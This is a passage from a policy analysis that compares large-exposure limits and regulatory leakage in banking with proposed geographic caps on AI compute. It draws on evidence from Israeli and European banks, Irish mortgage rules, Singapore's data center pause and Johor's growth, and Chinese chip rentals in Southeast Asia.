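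Kosenko and Michelson (2018), in *It Takes More than Two to Tango*, used the quarterly reports on large borrowers that Israel's seven largest banks sent to their supervisor between 2005 and 2015. The data cover about 214,000 exposures to 9,577 nonfinancial Israeli companies, with a continuing loan counted again each quarter. The researchers found 1,250 cases in which a company that had borrowed from one bank took on a second, and compared them with about 78,500 quarterly observations of companies that added no bank. They estimated how the odds of adding a bank change as a borrower gets closer to a limit, controlling for the size of its debt, the type of loan and the bank.

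A company's odds of adding a second bank rose by about 23 percent for each ten percentage points of bank capital by which its connected group came closer to the group limit. About 1.6 percent of companies added a second bank in an average quarter, so an increase of this size would raise that share to about 1.9 percent. The odds rose by about 9 percent for each percentage point of capital by which a company came closer to the single-borrower limit, though this estimate is only weakly significant.

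These results fit the idea that limits push borrowers to other banks, but the evidence has two weaknesses. First, few companies were near the single-borrower limit. The median company had used only about 0.2 of the 15 percentage points available, whether or not it added a bank, and the averages were about 0.5 points for companies that added a bank and 0.4 for those that did not. The single-borrower estimate therefore comes mainly from comparing small exposures with even smaller ones. Second, the group estimate treats companies that belonged to no group as having the whole allowance free, so part of the measured effect may come from belonging to a business group, regardless of the room left under its limit. Comparing companies before and after the group limit fell in 2012 would have been a stronger test.

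Kosenko and Michelson then examined which of the other banks the company chose. Existing relationships mattered most. The odds of being chosen were about eight times as high for a bank that had dealt with the borrower before as for an otherwise similar bank that had not, and about two and a half times as high for a bank already lending to another member of the borrower's group.

Similarity between the two banks mattered less. The new lender was somewhat more likely to be a bank whose share price moved with the first lender's. An increase of 0.1 in this correlation raised the odds by 6 to 9 percent, depending on the banks and years included. Similarity in the banks' actual loans, measured by the share going to each industry, made no significant difference after accounting for the other factors. The claim that borrowers pick banks with similar portfolios therefore depends largely on share prices,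 which also respond to general news about banks.

The researchers suggest that banks may want to resemble one another because a government is more likely to rescue many failing banks than one. This is possible, but they did not test it directly. A bank may also lend to a borrower because another bank's loan suggests the borrower is sound, and because it hopes to save money on checking for itself. That would be a problem for oversight even without any hope of a rescue, since several lenders may each rely on the others to watch the borrower.

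Whether the lenders cooperate also matters. In a syndicated loan, several banks lend under one agreement, share information and monitor the borrower together. Israeli banks made few such loans in this period, and most of the overlap came from separate loans by banks with no agreement between them. When a borrower with separate lenders gets into trouble, each lender has a reason to demand repayment before the others, and together they may bankrupt a company that could have recovered.

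The banks' loan books grew less alike between 2005 and 2015, the opposite of what we would expect if limits were the main influence on common exposure. For each pair of banks, the Bank of Israel calculated the correlation between the two banks' shares of lending to each large borrower. The average correlation, weighted by the banks' size, fell from 0.23 to 0.19. The simple average fell further, from 0.17 to 0.11, because the loan books of small banks diverged more than those of large ones.

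The central bank attributes the decline to a smaller role for large borrowers. Large exposures fell from 48 to 41 percent of the banks' lending, partly because the supervisor had told banks to reduce their exposure to the very largest borrowers. Limits can therefore increase overlap by leading some companies to borrow from more banks, or reduce it by cutting how much banks lend to large companies. The Israeli figures cannot separate the two effects, but they do show that tighter limits do not always produce more overlap. Overlap was lower at the end of the period than at the start, even though the group limit was tighter from 2012.

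### A reporting threshold in the euro area

Banks only have to report exposures that reach the 10 percent threshold, but the threshold still seems to affect how they treat their borrowers. Corell and Papoutsi (2024), in *Borrowing Beyond Bounds*, examined loans and securities linking 1,149 euro-area banks to about 92,000 companies from 2018 to 2023. Until June 2021, the European Union based the threshold on Tier 1 capital plus some Tier 2 capital, a weaker kind of protection that includes certain long-term debts. From then on, it counted only Tier 1. A bank with €90 million of Tier 1 and €30 million of Tier 2 capital therefore had to start reporting exposures at €9 million instead of €12 million.

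The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a threshold on the assumption that they are otherwise alike. A company that owes a bank 9.9 percent of the bank's capital should be much like one that owes 10.1 percent, so a jump in interest rates between them probably comes from the threshold. The test makes sense only for banks with at least 20 large exposures. Other banks have to report their 20 largest exposures anyway, so the 10 percent threshold makes no difference for them.

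After the change, companies just above the threshold paid 0.67 percentage points more on new loans than companies just below it, or €67,000 more a year on a €10 million loan. An earlier version of the study put the premium at 0.76 points, the figure Garcia-Appendini (2023) responded to in *Discussion*. The abstract of *Borrowing Beyond Bounds* (2024) that France's banking supervisor posted in August 2024 still included the older figure.

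The estimate of the premium is not very precise. It is based on about 800 observations, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 1.3 points. Two checks support it. Corell and Papoutsi found no jump among banks with fewer than 20 large exposures, or when they applied the new threshold to loans from before the change. But they also found no premium at the old threshold while it was in force, and Garcia-Appendini reasonably asks why. If reporting is costly, it should have been costly before 2021 as well.

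The premium was largest at small banks, about 1.5 percentage points, though this figure comes from only 165 observations. It was also high, at 1.3 points, for companies that borrowed from no more than two banks. Companies with more lenders paid no clear premium, presumably because they could borrow elsewhere. As in Israel, companies became more likely to add another lender as they came closer to their bank's threshold. At that point, the rules still allow the first bank to lend more.

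Evidence that banks deliberately keep loans below the threshold is mixed. After the threshold fell, exposures at small banks shifted from just above the new level to just below it. But Corell and Papoutsi found no statistically significant bunching, meaning an unusual number of exposures right below the threshold. They explain that the first result compares two periods while the second pools them. They also found no bunching among banks with fewer than 20 large exposures, but reporting rules give those banks no reason to stay below 10 percent. Garcia-Appendini called the first two results confusing, and they leave it unclear how common the practice is.

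Researchers also disagree about what causes the premium. Corell and Papoutsi interpret it as the cost of compliance, which banks pass on to customers with few alternatives. Garcia-Appendini thinks scrutiny is a more likely cause, because banks already had to track their large exposures and the new threshold added little paperwork. A bank that expects its supervisor to ask about a big loan may charge more for it or look for other customers. In that case, the premium would partly be a sign that the rule is working as intended. The premium should fade after a year or two if it reflects the setup costs of compliance, but should last and grow with the size of the exposure if it reflects scrutiny.

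### The case for limits

None of this evidence suggests that banks would be safer without limits. The Basel Committee found in 1991 that many major bank failures came from concentrated lending. The Bank of Israel, whose own economists documented the side effect, still prefers to have limits because it considers the risk from overlapping loans "secondary in importance" to the risk from one very large borrower. Kosenko and Michelson would also keep the limits, but would have supervisors track how similar banks are becoming, which is information no single bank has.

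A limit on large exposures makes it less likely that one borrower's default will ruin a bank, but it can spread the losses across several banks. Suppose a company wants to borrow €2 billion, and there are four banks with €2 billion of capital each. With no limit, one bank could lend the whole sum, and a default with no repayment would wipe out its capital. If each bank could lend the company no more than 25 percent of its capital, the company would have to borrow €500 million from each of the four. A default would then cost every bank a quarter of its capital without ruining any of them. Spreading the loan is worse only if the banks are already weak or several such companies fail together. The limit therefore works best when banks have enough capital to absorb shared losses. It is less effective if large borrowers move to lenders outside the rule.

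Limits can restrain risk inside a banking group as well. A group may own banks in several countries, and some governments cap how much the local bank can lend to its foreign parent or sister companies. Five EU countries set a hard limit, typically 100 percent of the local bank's Tier 1 capital. Others leave the matter to supervisors, some of whom can add conditions. The national power to set hard limits ends in 2028. Of the banking rules studied here, this one most resembles a geographic cap on compute, since it restricts how much one company may move across a border.

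Cuijpers and Vlahu (2026), in *Cross-border banking, intragroup exposures, and risk-taking*, a working paper from the Dutch central bank, modeled what may happen when these limits are removed. In their model, a banker runs a parent bank and a foreign subsidiary and divides the group's money between safe and risky investments in the two countries. The parent has access to the riskier investments. When the limit is relaxed, the banker moves more money from the subsidiary to the parent and takes more risk at home. The effect is stronger when the subsidiary is large.

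More capital in the subsidiary makes the problem worse, even though capital normally makes a bank safer. The limit on lending to the parent is a share of the subsidiary's capital, so if the limit is 100 percent, a subsidiary with €1 billion of capital can lend its parent €1 billion, and one with €2 billion can lend twice as much. The caps in the AI Diffusion rule, which were shares of a company's total computing power, would have grown in the same way. In the model, requiring the subsidiary to hold more cash and other liquid assets helps because it leaves less money to send to the parent.

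The model shows that relaxing limits can increase risk, but not that it will on balance. Cuijpers and Vlahu deliberately left out the benefits of moving money within a group, such as rescuing a subsidiary that is short of cash. They also report that cross-border lending within groups is about a third as high in countries with strict limits. That fits the model, but banks in those countries are also smaller, and the comparison does not show that the limits caused the difference. When the national limits end in 2028, researchers will be able to compare the same banking groups before and after, which should provide better evidence.

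## Lending that moves to lenders or places outside a limit

A company that has borrowed all it can from one bank may go to another bank under the same limit, as some Israeli companies seem to have done, or to a lender that the limit does not cover. Borrowing from an uncovered lender is an example of leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to firms or places outside a rule. In the best-measured case, British capital requirements, leakage undid about a third of the rule's effect on lending.

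### How leakage works

When a rule forbids part of an activity or makes it more expensive for the firms it covers, those firms raise their prices or turn customers away. The customers look elsewhere, and firms outside the rule expand to serve them. How much business moves depends on whether the outside firms can do the same job. For example, a new lender often knows little about a company that has used one bank for twenty years, and may refuse it or charge it more.

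The leakage rate is the increase in activity by uncovered firms divided by the initial reduction by covered firms. If covered banks cut their lending by €100 million and other lenders respond by lending €30 million more, the leakage rate is 30 percent and total lending falls by €70 million.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the rule. Reinhardt and Sowerbutts (2015) point out in *Regulatory arbitrage in action* that a regulator that wants sturdier domestic banks loses little if borrowers turn to foreign ones, but a regulator that wants people to borrow less has a problem. Similarly, if a government caps chips in one country to limit what that country could seize, the cap still serves its purpose when the chips go to other countries, but not when operators the cap doesn't cover install them in the same country.

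### British banks and foreign branches

Between 1998 and 2007, Britain's bank regulator, the Financial Services Authority, set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank and changed it from time to time. The minimums ranged from 8 to 23 percent of risk-weighted assets. They applied to British banks and to foreign banks' British subsidiaries, which are separate companies, but not to foreign banks' British branches. A branch is legally part of its parent and answers to the parent's home regulator, which typically required 8 percent.

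In *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) compared how 104 covered banks and 173 branches lent to businesses outside the financial sector. When a covered bank's requirement rose by one percentage point, its lending growth fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points over about a year.

The researchers argue that the regulator was unlikely to have raised requirements at banks that were about to lend less anyway, because it based requirements mostly on how a bank was organized and how well its systems worked. They also found that changes in bad loans did not predict changes in requirements, and they used employment in each bank's main industries to account for changes in demand for loans.

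They then matched each branch with the covered banks that lent to the same industries. When higher requirements cut those banks' lending by 1 percent, the branch's lending rose by about 3 percent. Branches were much smaller, though. The average branch lent £630 million and the average covered bank £9.5 billion. Allowing for size and for the larger number of branches, the leakage rate is

3.0 × (0.63 / 9.5) × (173 / 104) ≈ 0.33.

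About two thirds of the reduction therefore remained. Leakage weakened the rule considerably, but the rule still worked.

The true leakage rate was probably somewhat higher, since the calculation leaves out loans made directly from abroad and bonds that companies issued instead of borrowing from a bank. Aiyar and colleagues think branches accounted for most of the leakage, because lending to businesses usually takes local knowledge. The study also measured what happened when the regulator changed one bank's requirement at a time, and a bank may cut its lending less if all its competitors face the same increase.

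### Moving loans within a banking group

Some banking groups own both banks and non-bank subsidiaries, such as broker-dealers, which take no deposits and face lighter regulation. *Banking on Nonbanks* (Albuquerque, Cerutti and colleagues, 2026), written for the International Monetary Fund, studied syndicated loans by 963 banking groups in 27 countries from 2005 to 2023. It compared how a group's banks and non-banks lent to the same company in the same quarter, after governments tightened restrictions on lending, reserve requirements or rules tied to stress tests.

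After a tightening of one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, the groups' banks lent 1 percent less and their non-banks 1 percent more. The researchers estimate that the increase in non-bank lending offset more than half of the fall in bank lending on average. That estimate is approximate, because non-banks made about 32 percent of the groups' syndicated loans in 2024, and at that share, equal and opposite changes of 1 percent would offset about 47 percent of the fall. The data also rarely include each lender's contribution to a loan, so the researchers assumed that the banks arranging it provided half. American groups, which do more than half of their syndicated lending through non-banks, account for most of the result.

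When governments tightened capital rules, by contrast, the non-bank subsidiaries cut their lending relative to the banks. This is probably because regulators apply capital rules to a whole group, so a group gains nothing by moving a loan between subsidiaries. The AI Diffusion rule had a similar safeguard, since it counted the chips of parents and subsidiaries together.

A leakage rate measures how much lending moves, which can be a poor guide to the risk. Albuquerque and colleagues found little sign that the extra loans went disproportionately to risky companies. But Bednarek, Briukhova and colleagues (2025) found that non-banks in Germany expanded into riskier parts of the market after European regulators suddenly raised capital requirements for some banks in 2011. Even a low leakage rate could make compute harder to monitor if the chips that moved went to operators who report to nobody.

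### Ireland's mortgage limits

Lending can also shift without any customer leaving the banks that a limit covers. In February 2015, Ireland's central bank limited mortgages on borrowers' own homes to 3.5 times the borrower's income and, in most cases, 80 percent of the home's value. First-time buyers could borrow a larger share of the value, and banks could exceed the limits on a minority of their loans.

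Acharya, Bergant and colleagues (2019), in *The Anatomy of the Transmission of Macroprudential Policies*, used data on individual loans from five banks that made over 90 percent of the country's mortgages. In the year before news of the limits became public, 43 percent of mortgage lending by value would have broken them. Yet total mortgage lending kept growing after February 2015, because the banks made more loans that fit the rules.

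Many of those loans went to different people in different places. High-income borrowers and those in rural counties, where homes were cheaper, had the most room under the limits. To find out whether the banks were driving the change, the researchers calculated how much of each bank's earlier lending would have exceeded the limits. Compared with less exposed banks, a bank that was one standard deviation more exposed by this measure cut lending to the lowest-earning fifth of borrowers by 10 percent and raised it to the highest-earning fifth by 15 percent. The high earners also took on more debt relative to the value of their homes.

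The limits did slow house price growth where it was fastest. In the counties where borrowers had been closest to the limits, mainly around Dublin, annual growth fell from well above 20 percent to about 4 percent, while in the other counties it stayed roughly the same.

However, the banks took more risk elsewhere. Lending to companies grew about 10 percentage points more at a bank one standard deviation more exposed to the mortgage rules, and lending to the riskiest companies grew about 20 points more. More exposed banks also bought more high-yield securities. Acharya and colleagues conclude that banks were trying to keep their overall risk at the level they preferred. With only five banks, it is hard to rule out other reasons why some of them expanded their company lending. The study compares banks with one another, so it does not give a leakage rate for the country.

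An operator under a geographic cap might similarly reserve its capped chips for the customers who pay most and spend the rest of its budget on equipment that the cap doesn't count.

### Who gains from displaced lending

Countries that receive displaced lending may benefit from it. *Supervisory arbitrage and real effects* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2025) studies agreements in which bank supervisors in different countries share information or inspect banks together. Suppose a banking group based in country A has subsidiaries in B and C. If A and B sign an agreement, the group finds it harder to take risks in B and has a reason to lend more in C.

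The researchers studied 1,617 loans from 1995 to 2020, comparing loans that different lenders made to the same company in the same year. Subsidiaries made larger and cheaper loans when agreements covered more of their group's business in other countries. Safe and profitable companies gained the most. Companies that borrowed from these subsidiaries invested more in equipment and research and earned higher profits, but added fewer jobs.

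The estimated size of the effect is hard to believe. In the main results, an increase of one standard deviation in coverage is associated with loans about 24 times as large. When the researchers measured how close the cooperation was, rather than only whether an agreement existed, the figure was about 2.5 times. The results on investment and profits come from fewer than 300 observations. I put more weight on the direction of these findings than on their size.

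Beck and colleagues do not recommend escaping supervision, because what helps borrowers may weaken financial stability. But they suggest that the gains to borrowers may help explain why some countries keep looser standards and cooperate little. A country that hopes to attract data centers has a similar reason to stay out of an agreement that caps them.

### Reciprocity

One remedy for leakage is reciprocity, in which a country applies another country's rule to its own banks. When Norway raises its countercyclical capital buffer, the extra capital that banks build up in good times, a German bank must apply the Norwegian rate to its loans in Norway. The Basel standard requires this for buffers of up to 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. Governments could write similar rules for compute.

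In the European Union, reciprocity is voluntary for most other measures of this kind. A country can ask the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, to recommend that other countries copy its rule. Those countries must then copy it or explain why not, and they may exempt banks with little lending that the rule covers. Baptista, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary reciprocity of macroprudential measures*, report that 13 of 28 countries complied fully in the first two years, and that all 30 did between mid-2021 and mid-2023. Surveyed authorities thought the system worked well. Their most frequent complaint was a lack of data on which loans a foreign rule covered.

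The best evidence that reciprocity might reduce leakage is indirect, since high compliance doesn't prove that it does. Reinhardt and Sowerbutts collected more than 1,000 policy actions in 68 countries. They found that after a country tightened capital rules, its companies and households borrowed more from foreign banks, whose branches and cross-border loans those rules often didn't cover. They found no such increase after a country tightened lending standards, such as limits on mortgages. Those standards usually apply to every loan sold in a country, whoever sells it, so they give foreign banks no advantage. This fits the idea that covering every lender prevents leakage, though foreign banks may also find it harder to compete for mortgages. For capital buffers aimed at one sector, Cantone (2019) found "some evidence" in favor of compulsory reciprocity where foreign banks' exposures are large,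 but used a hypothetical scenario.

Even full reciprocity can leave a gap, because it covers lenders and not their customers. In *When foreign capital buffers come home*, Imbierowicz, Loeffler and colleagues followed German companies with subsidiaries in ten European countries that introduced capital buffers between 2014 and 2019. Germany kept its own buffer at zero. For each percentage point of buffer, bank lending to the subsidiaries fell by about 10.6 percent. The German parents replaced all of the lost lending with their own loans, and then borrowed 4 percent more from banks in Germany and 15 percent more from other lenders there. The parents' probability of default rose by about a quarter.

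No bank had broken or avoided the rule. The foreign supervisor could see bank lending fall and the German supervisor could see the parent borrow more, but neither could see the loan between parent and subsidiary that linked the two. An AI developer with offices in several countries could similarly rent compute through its parent company when its local supplier reaches a cap.

### Which of these rules are exposure limits

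Almost none of this evidence comes from exposure limits. The only exposure limit among the rules that European countries have asked one another to copy was French. From July 2018 to mid-2023, France limited its most important banks' exposure to any large, highly indebted French company to 5 percent of their Tier 1 capital, instead of the usual 25 percent. A bank with €40 billion of Tier 1 capital could therefore lend such a company €2 billion instead of €10 billion. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2019) recommended that the rest of the EU apply the limit too. Britain adopted it, and the PRA Rulebook for British banks still contained it in 2022, after Britain had left the EU. France later replaced its limit with a capital requirement. Under the plan described in Reuters' *France tightens limits for bank exposure to highly-indebted companies* (2023), four large banks would hold extra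 capital equal to 3 percent of such exposures above 5 percent of the banks' equity. The new rule makes very large loans to these companies more expensive, but does not forbid them at the 5 percent mark.

| Rule | Kind of rule | Measured leakage |
|---|---|---|
| British requirements, 1998–2007 | Capital requirement | About one third, to foreign branches |
| Rules in the IMF study, 2005–2023 | Mostly lending restrictions and reserve requirements | More than half, within banking groups |
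| Irish mortgage rules, 2015 | Loan limit | No overall rate |
| Supervisory agreements, 1995–2020 | Closer supervision, no numerical limit | No overall rate |
| European capital buffers, 2014–2019 | Capital requirement | Parents replaced all the lost bank loans |
| French rule, 2018–2023 | Exposure limit | None of these studies measured it |

These studies are good evidence that restricted activity moves, most easily to a sister company or a competitor already in the market, but poor evidence of how much compute would move under a cap. A capital requirement makes each loan a little more expensive, and a bank that accepts the cost can keep lending. A cap doesn't restrict an operator until the operator reaches it, and then it rules out any further expansion. Leakage from a cap would therefore come mostly from the largest operators, and might be zero for years before rising quickly.

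Uncovered AI firms would also respond more slowly than uncovered lenders. A foreign branch in London could make a larger loan within weeks, whereas a new data center needs land, electricity and chips. Only a few manufacturers make the chips, so a government that controls their sale can reach buyers whom a rule for data center operators would miss. The AI Diffusion rule took this approach, so it is more like the lending standards that apply to every loan than the British capital requirements. But its exemption for small orders would still have let some buyers expand outside the quotas.

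## Where data centers go when a country or region is capped

The best evidence on where operators would build after reaching a geographic cap comes from places that have limited data centers for other reasons, mainly to save electricity. Singapore, for example, stopped approving new data centers in 2019, and within seven years the neighboring Malaysian state of Johor had about as much capacity as Singapore.

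### From banks to operators

To apply the banking evidence to compute, each part of a large-exposure limit needs a counterpart:

| Banking | Compute |
|---|---|
| Bank | Operator |
| Borrower | Host state |
| Money at stake with the borrower | Chips in the host state |
| The bank's capital | The operator's total compute |
| The borrower defaults | The host state seizes or closes the data centers, or a war destroys them |

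The main purpose of the banking limit also applies well to chips. If an operator with 1,000,000 chips keeps no more than 70,000 in any one host state, no single government can take more than 7 percent of them.

The fourth row is a weaker match. A bank's capital is a cushion against losses and is much smaller than its loan book. The 25 percent limit lets a bank with €80 billion of loans and €4 billion of capital have up to €1 billion at stake with one borrower, which is 1.25 percent of its loans. An operator's total compute is more like the whole loan book, so a 7 percent limit on compute is looser than it looks next to the banks' 25 percent. An operator has a cushion only if it keeps spare chips, and few will do that while customers are waiting for capacity.

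Chips are also slow to move. A bank can reduce its exposure to a country by letting loans run out, but an operator would have to dismantle a working data center. This matters less when the operator is growing fast. If it has 10 percent of its chips in one country and doubles its total in a year by adding chips elsewhere, that share falls to 5 percent without any chips leaving.

A cap that spreads an operator's chips across more countries reduces the number that one government can seize, but it can also make theft of the model's weights more likely, because the operator can run a copy of the model in each country. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that someone steals the weights from the operator's sites in any given country, independently of the others. If all the operator's foreign chips are in one country, the annual risk of theft abroad is 2 percent. If a cap makes it use four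 countries, the risk is 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8 percent, which is nearly four times as high. The result would be different if the cap moved chips from a badly guarded country to well-guarded ones.

The last difference is who gets hurt. When a borrower defaults, the bank's shareholders lose money first, so it makes sense to base the limit on the bank's capital. A stolen or misused model may harm people unconnected to the operator, and the harm depends on the model and the number of chips running it. A 7 percent limit lets an operator with 10 million chips put 700,000 in one country, but an operator with 100,000 chips can put only 7,000 there. If the worry is what a government could do with the chips it seized, a fixed limit on the total in each country makes more sense than a percentage of each company's compute.

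### Five operators in one country

Much as in banking, a limit on each operator does not prevent common exposure. Under a 7 percent limit, five operators with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents each can still place 70,000 apiece in the same country. That leaves 350,000 H100-equivalents dependent on one government, about a fifth of all the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

Now suppose each operator needs 950,000 chips to serve its customers and keeps the other 50,000 spare. If only one operator loses its chips in the country, perhaps in a dispute over taxes, it has 930,000 left and is 20,000 short. It can rent those from the other four, which have 200,000 spare chips between them. If the government closes all five operators' data centers, each is 20,000 short and none has chips to rent out, so their emergency plans fail.

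The host state also gains bargaining power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that even a single-digit share of the world's compute would let a country do real harm if it could credibly threaten to take the chips offline. A 7 percent limit on each company allows a share of that size.

The operators could avoid this by choosing five different countries, but the limit gives them no reason to. They all want electricity quickly and are likely to find it in the same places. Epoch AI estimates that a single DayOne data center campus in Johor has 584,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than the five operators have in the example, and about twice what the 2025 US rule would have allowed one approved national operator to have in a country by now.

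### Singapore's pause and the growth of Johor

From 2019, Singapore had what DCD's *After the moratorium* describes as an "implicit" moratorium on new data centers, without a formal ban. The government officially lifted it in January 2022. Singapore had more than 70 data centers in 2021, with about 1,000 megawatts (MW) of capacity, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022). The ministry wanted their growth to be consistent with Singapore's climate commitments, and said it would be more selective in future.

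Singapore then limited new data center construction to 60 MW a year, according to MET Property's *Johor Emerges as Data Centre Hotspot as Singapore Hits Capacity Wall*. It had added roughly 150 MW a year between 2015 and 2020, according to iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*. In May 2024 the government announced that it would allow at least 300 MW more in the near term.

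Johor is across a narrow strait from Singapore, close enough to serve users there with little delay. Its total data center supply grew a hundredfold in five years to nearly 1,600 MW, according to DC Byte's *Data Centres in Johor* (2024), but most of that was still planned or under construction. Operating capacity then rose from 400 MW to 897 MW in a single year, as Humphreys (2026) reports, and reached 1,110 MW in the first half of 2026. EdgeProp's *Johor leads Asia Pacific data centre pipeline* puts Singapore's at 1,118 MW.

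AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) calls Johor the "overwhelming" beneficiary of the moratorium and puts the benefit at $35 billion. The pause clearly helped Johor, but it can't explain all of Johor's growth. If Singapore had kept adding 150 MW a year from the end of 2021 to the middle of 2026, it would have reached about 1,675 MW, around 560 MW more than it did. Even if all of that missing capacity had gone to Johor, it would account for only half of what operates there. The estimate is rough, since the AI boom might have made Singapore grow faster than before. But Johor's operating capacity grew most after the pause had ended, which also suggests that the pause wasn't the only cause.

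Several other causes probably contributed. Land and electricity were cheaper in Johor. A property consultant quoted by Malay Mail (2025) credits Malaysia's national planning guidelines, which helped developers obtain land and power. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Rise of Johor as Data Centre Hub* (2024) also cites economic cooperation between Malaysia and Singapore. Chinese demand may have mattered more than any of these. In early 2024, Bridge Data Centres and the Chinese company GDS, whose international business is now DayOne, together ran 92 percent of Johor's operating capacity. Garcia Herrero's *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) links both Bridge and DayOne to China, mainly through ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Chinese tenants had a reason to rent in Malaysia whatever Singapore did, because US export controls kept the best chips out of China.

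Counting Malaysia's power approvals as relocated data centers would greatly exaggerate the effect of Singapore's pause. Developers had secured approval for 12.3 GW of electricity supply by August 2026, according to The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026). Data centers had contracted for 2.346 GW and were drawing 1.374 GW, according to The Star's *Data centres using just 58.5% of contracted power, says Fadillah* (2026). Actual use was about a ninth of the approved amount.

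Electric power is also a poor measure of AI compute. The first two buildings on DayOne's campus had about 680 H100-equivalents per megawatt at the end of 2024, while the whole campus now has about 1,230 per megawatt. A limit in megawatts, like Singapore's, lets operators nearly double their compute by installing newer chips, whereas a cap in H100-equivalents would limit the compute itself.

Malaysia has since become stricter. Johor has vetted projects more closely since 2024 and banned two types of data center that use a lot of water. In December 2026 the digital ministry said the connection charge for data centers was RM89.64 per kilowatt, up from RM8.50, according to Free Malaysia Today's *New data centre projects subject to higher load connection charge* (2026). A property analyst told AsiaOne that investors were asking more about Thailand, where developers are building larger campuses.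 Demand that left one country may therefore move again when the next one tightens its rules.

### Limits in Europe and the United States

Dublin had a similar problem with electricity. In 2022 Ireland's grid operator, EirGrid, said it did not expect to connect more data centers around the city until about 2028. Some developers stayed and planned to generate their own power, which would not help an operator that had reached a cap on chips. A cap would therefore probably cause more relocation than Dublin's grid limits did.

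In Germany, new data centers may wait up to seven years for a grid connection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite reports that some developers are turning to neighboring Belgium instead, much as projects moved from Singapore to nearby Johor. Moving nearby makes sense for inference, but a cap might send training much farther away.

The local moratoria of 2026 in the United States are too recent to show where projects went. A typical American data center takes about two years from final approval to first operation, so a project that a county turned away in 2026 is unlikely to be running elsewhere before 2028. Many such projects will probably stay in the country, since the wait for a grid connection is up to seven years in Northern Virginia but only one to three years in the United States as a whole. A project that moves from Virginia to Texas is still in the United States, so these moratoria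 provide little evidence of what a national cap would do.

### Why speed decides the next location

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100 MW AI data center in ten countries, covering its costs, taxes and revenue over twelve years. Their American example is worth about $10 billion over its life. These changes would reduce its value by the following amounts:

| Change to the US data center | Loss in value |
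|---|---|
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

Delay is expensive because a data center of this size could earn nearly $200 million a month at the prices the researchers assumed. Electricity matters less, since it costs less than a tenth of annual revenue. Cheap land and labor also save little, because most of the construction budget goes to chips and other computing equipment, which cost about the same everywhere.

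Countries therefore compete mostly on speed. The researchers estimate that a project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. They rank the Emirates first and the United States second, followed by Finland, Canada and India. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth.

The ranking suggests that a cap on one popular host country, even one intended to spread compute around, could increase concentration in the United States, which already has most of the world's compute. The United States is the next best choice for an operator that has used up its allowance in the Emirates. A 100 MW data center is worth about 3.5 percent more in the Emirates, or roughly $350 million, so the operator would lose that much by building in the United States instead.

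The operator could also wait, since a share limit rises as the company's total compute grows. If that total doubles every year, the limit rises by 10 percent in about seven weeks. Even a three-month delay costs only about half as much as moving from the Emirates to the United States. Share limits may therefore displace few data centers as long as operators grow quickly and plan ahead, but they may displace many if growth stops. A fixed limit, by contrast, becomes tighter the faster operators grow.

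These figures are rough. The researchers relied mainly on public data and warn that the trends are more reliable than any specific number. For example, the estimated cost of delay falls from $353 million for the first six months to $190 million for the next six, then rises to $334 million for the six after that, with no obvious reason for the dip. The model also leaves out Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil. It values one data center at a time, but if a cap sent dozens of projects to Finland at once, the grid there would run out of spare capacity and the wait would grow.

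War can also change the ranking. The baseline excludes the 2026 war with Iran. In the study's prolonged-war scenario, with a one-year delay and higher building and insurance costs, the Emirates fall to sixth place, 7.8 percent behind the United States. An operator may leave a dangerous host state for financial reasons before any cap requires it to.

### Forecasts made under the 2025 rule

Before the government dropped the AI Diffusion rule, *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) used a database of individual data centers to compare companies' plans with the rule's limits. It found that the large American cloud companies were mostly well within the limits because so much of their compute was in the United States. Microsoft's plans for Malaysia would have brought the company right up to the 7 percent limit, and Oracle was far over the limits.

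At the time, developers were building about 3 gigawatts of data centers in Malaysia, many of them for tenants who would have struggled to get chips under the rule. American companies were the obvious ones to take over the space, but Microsoft had almost no allowance left there. Patel and colleagues expected demand to shift to American operators abroad or return to the United States, and thought the total number of chips sold might hardly change.

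This is a forecast of almost complete leakage. The rule was meant to keep chips in trusted hands rather than reduce the total, so this outcome would have counted as a success. It would also have left fewer operators with a larger share of the world's compute. The forecast depends on the United States having enough electricity for the returning projects, but Patel and colleagues themselves noted that power shortages were pushing developers abroad, and mentioned a planned 4.75-gigawatt campus in Brazil.

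### Chinese tenants in Southeast Asia

US controls on China are the closest example of how companies respond to a national limit on chips, although they are nearer to a ban than a cap. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even for use in other countries (CM Trade Law, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). The remaining option for these companies was to rent chips instead of buying them.

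Garcia Herrero cites an estimate that computing power rented abroad makes up 23 percent of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32 percent in 2027. About two thirds of overseas rental demand is in Southeast Asia, which implies that roughly 15 percent of the computing power available to Chinese companies is there.

The share of Southeast Asian data centers that serve Chinese companies is hard to measure because tenants' identities are often secret. Counting known owners and tenants, Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of operating capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China. The share is above 45 percent in Malaysia and Thailand. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the four-country figure would be 63 percent.

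Some of this capacity would exist without export controls, since Chinese internet companies have customers in the region. The new US rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license to serve Chinese companies but exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what people see. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Chinese companies also rent chips in Malaysia and Thailand to train AI models. Training doesn't need to happen near local users, so this rented capacity is the best evidence that the controls moved Chinese compute abroad.

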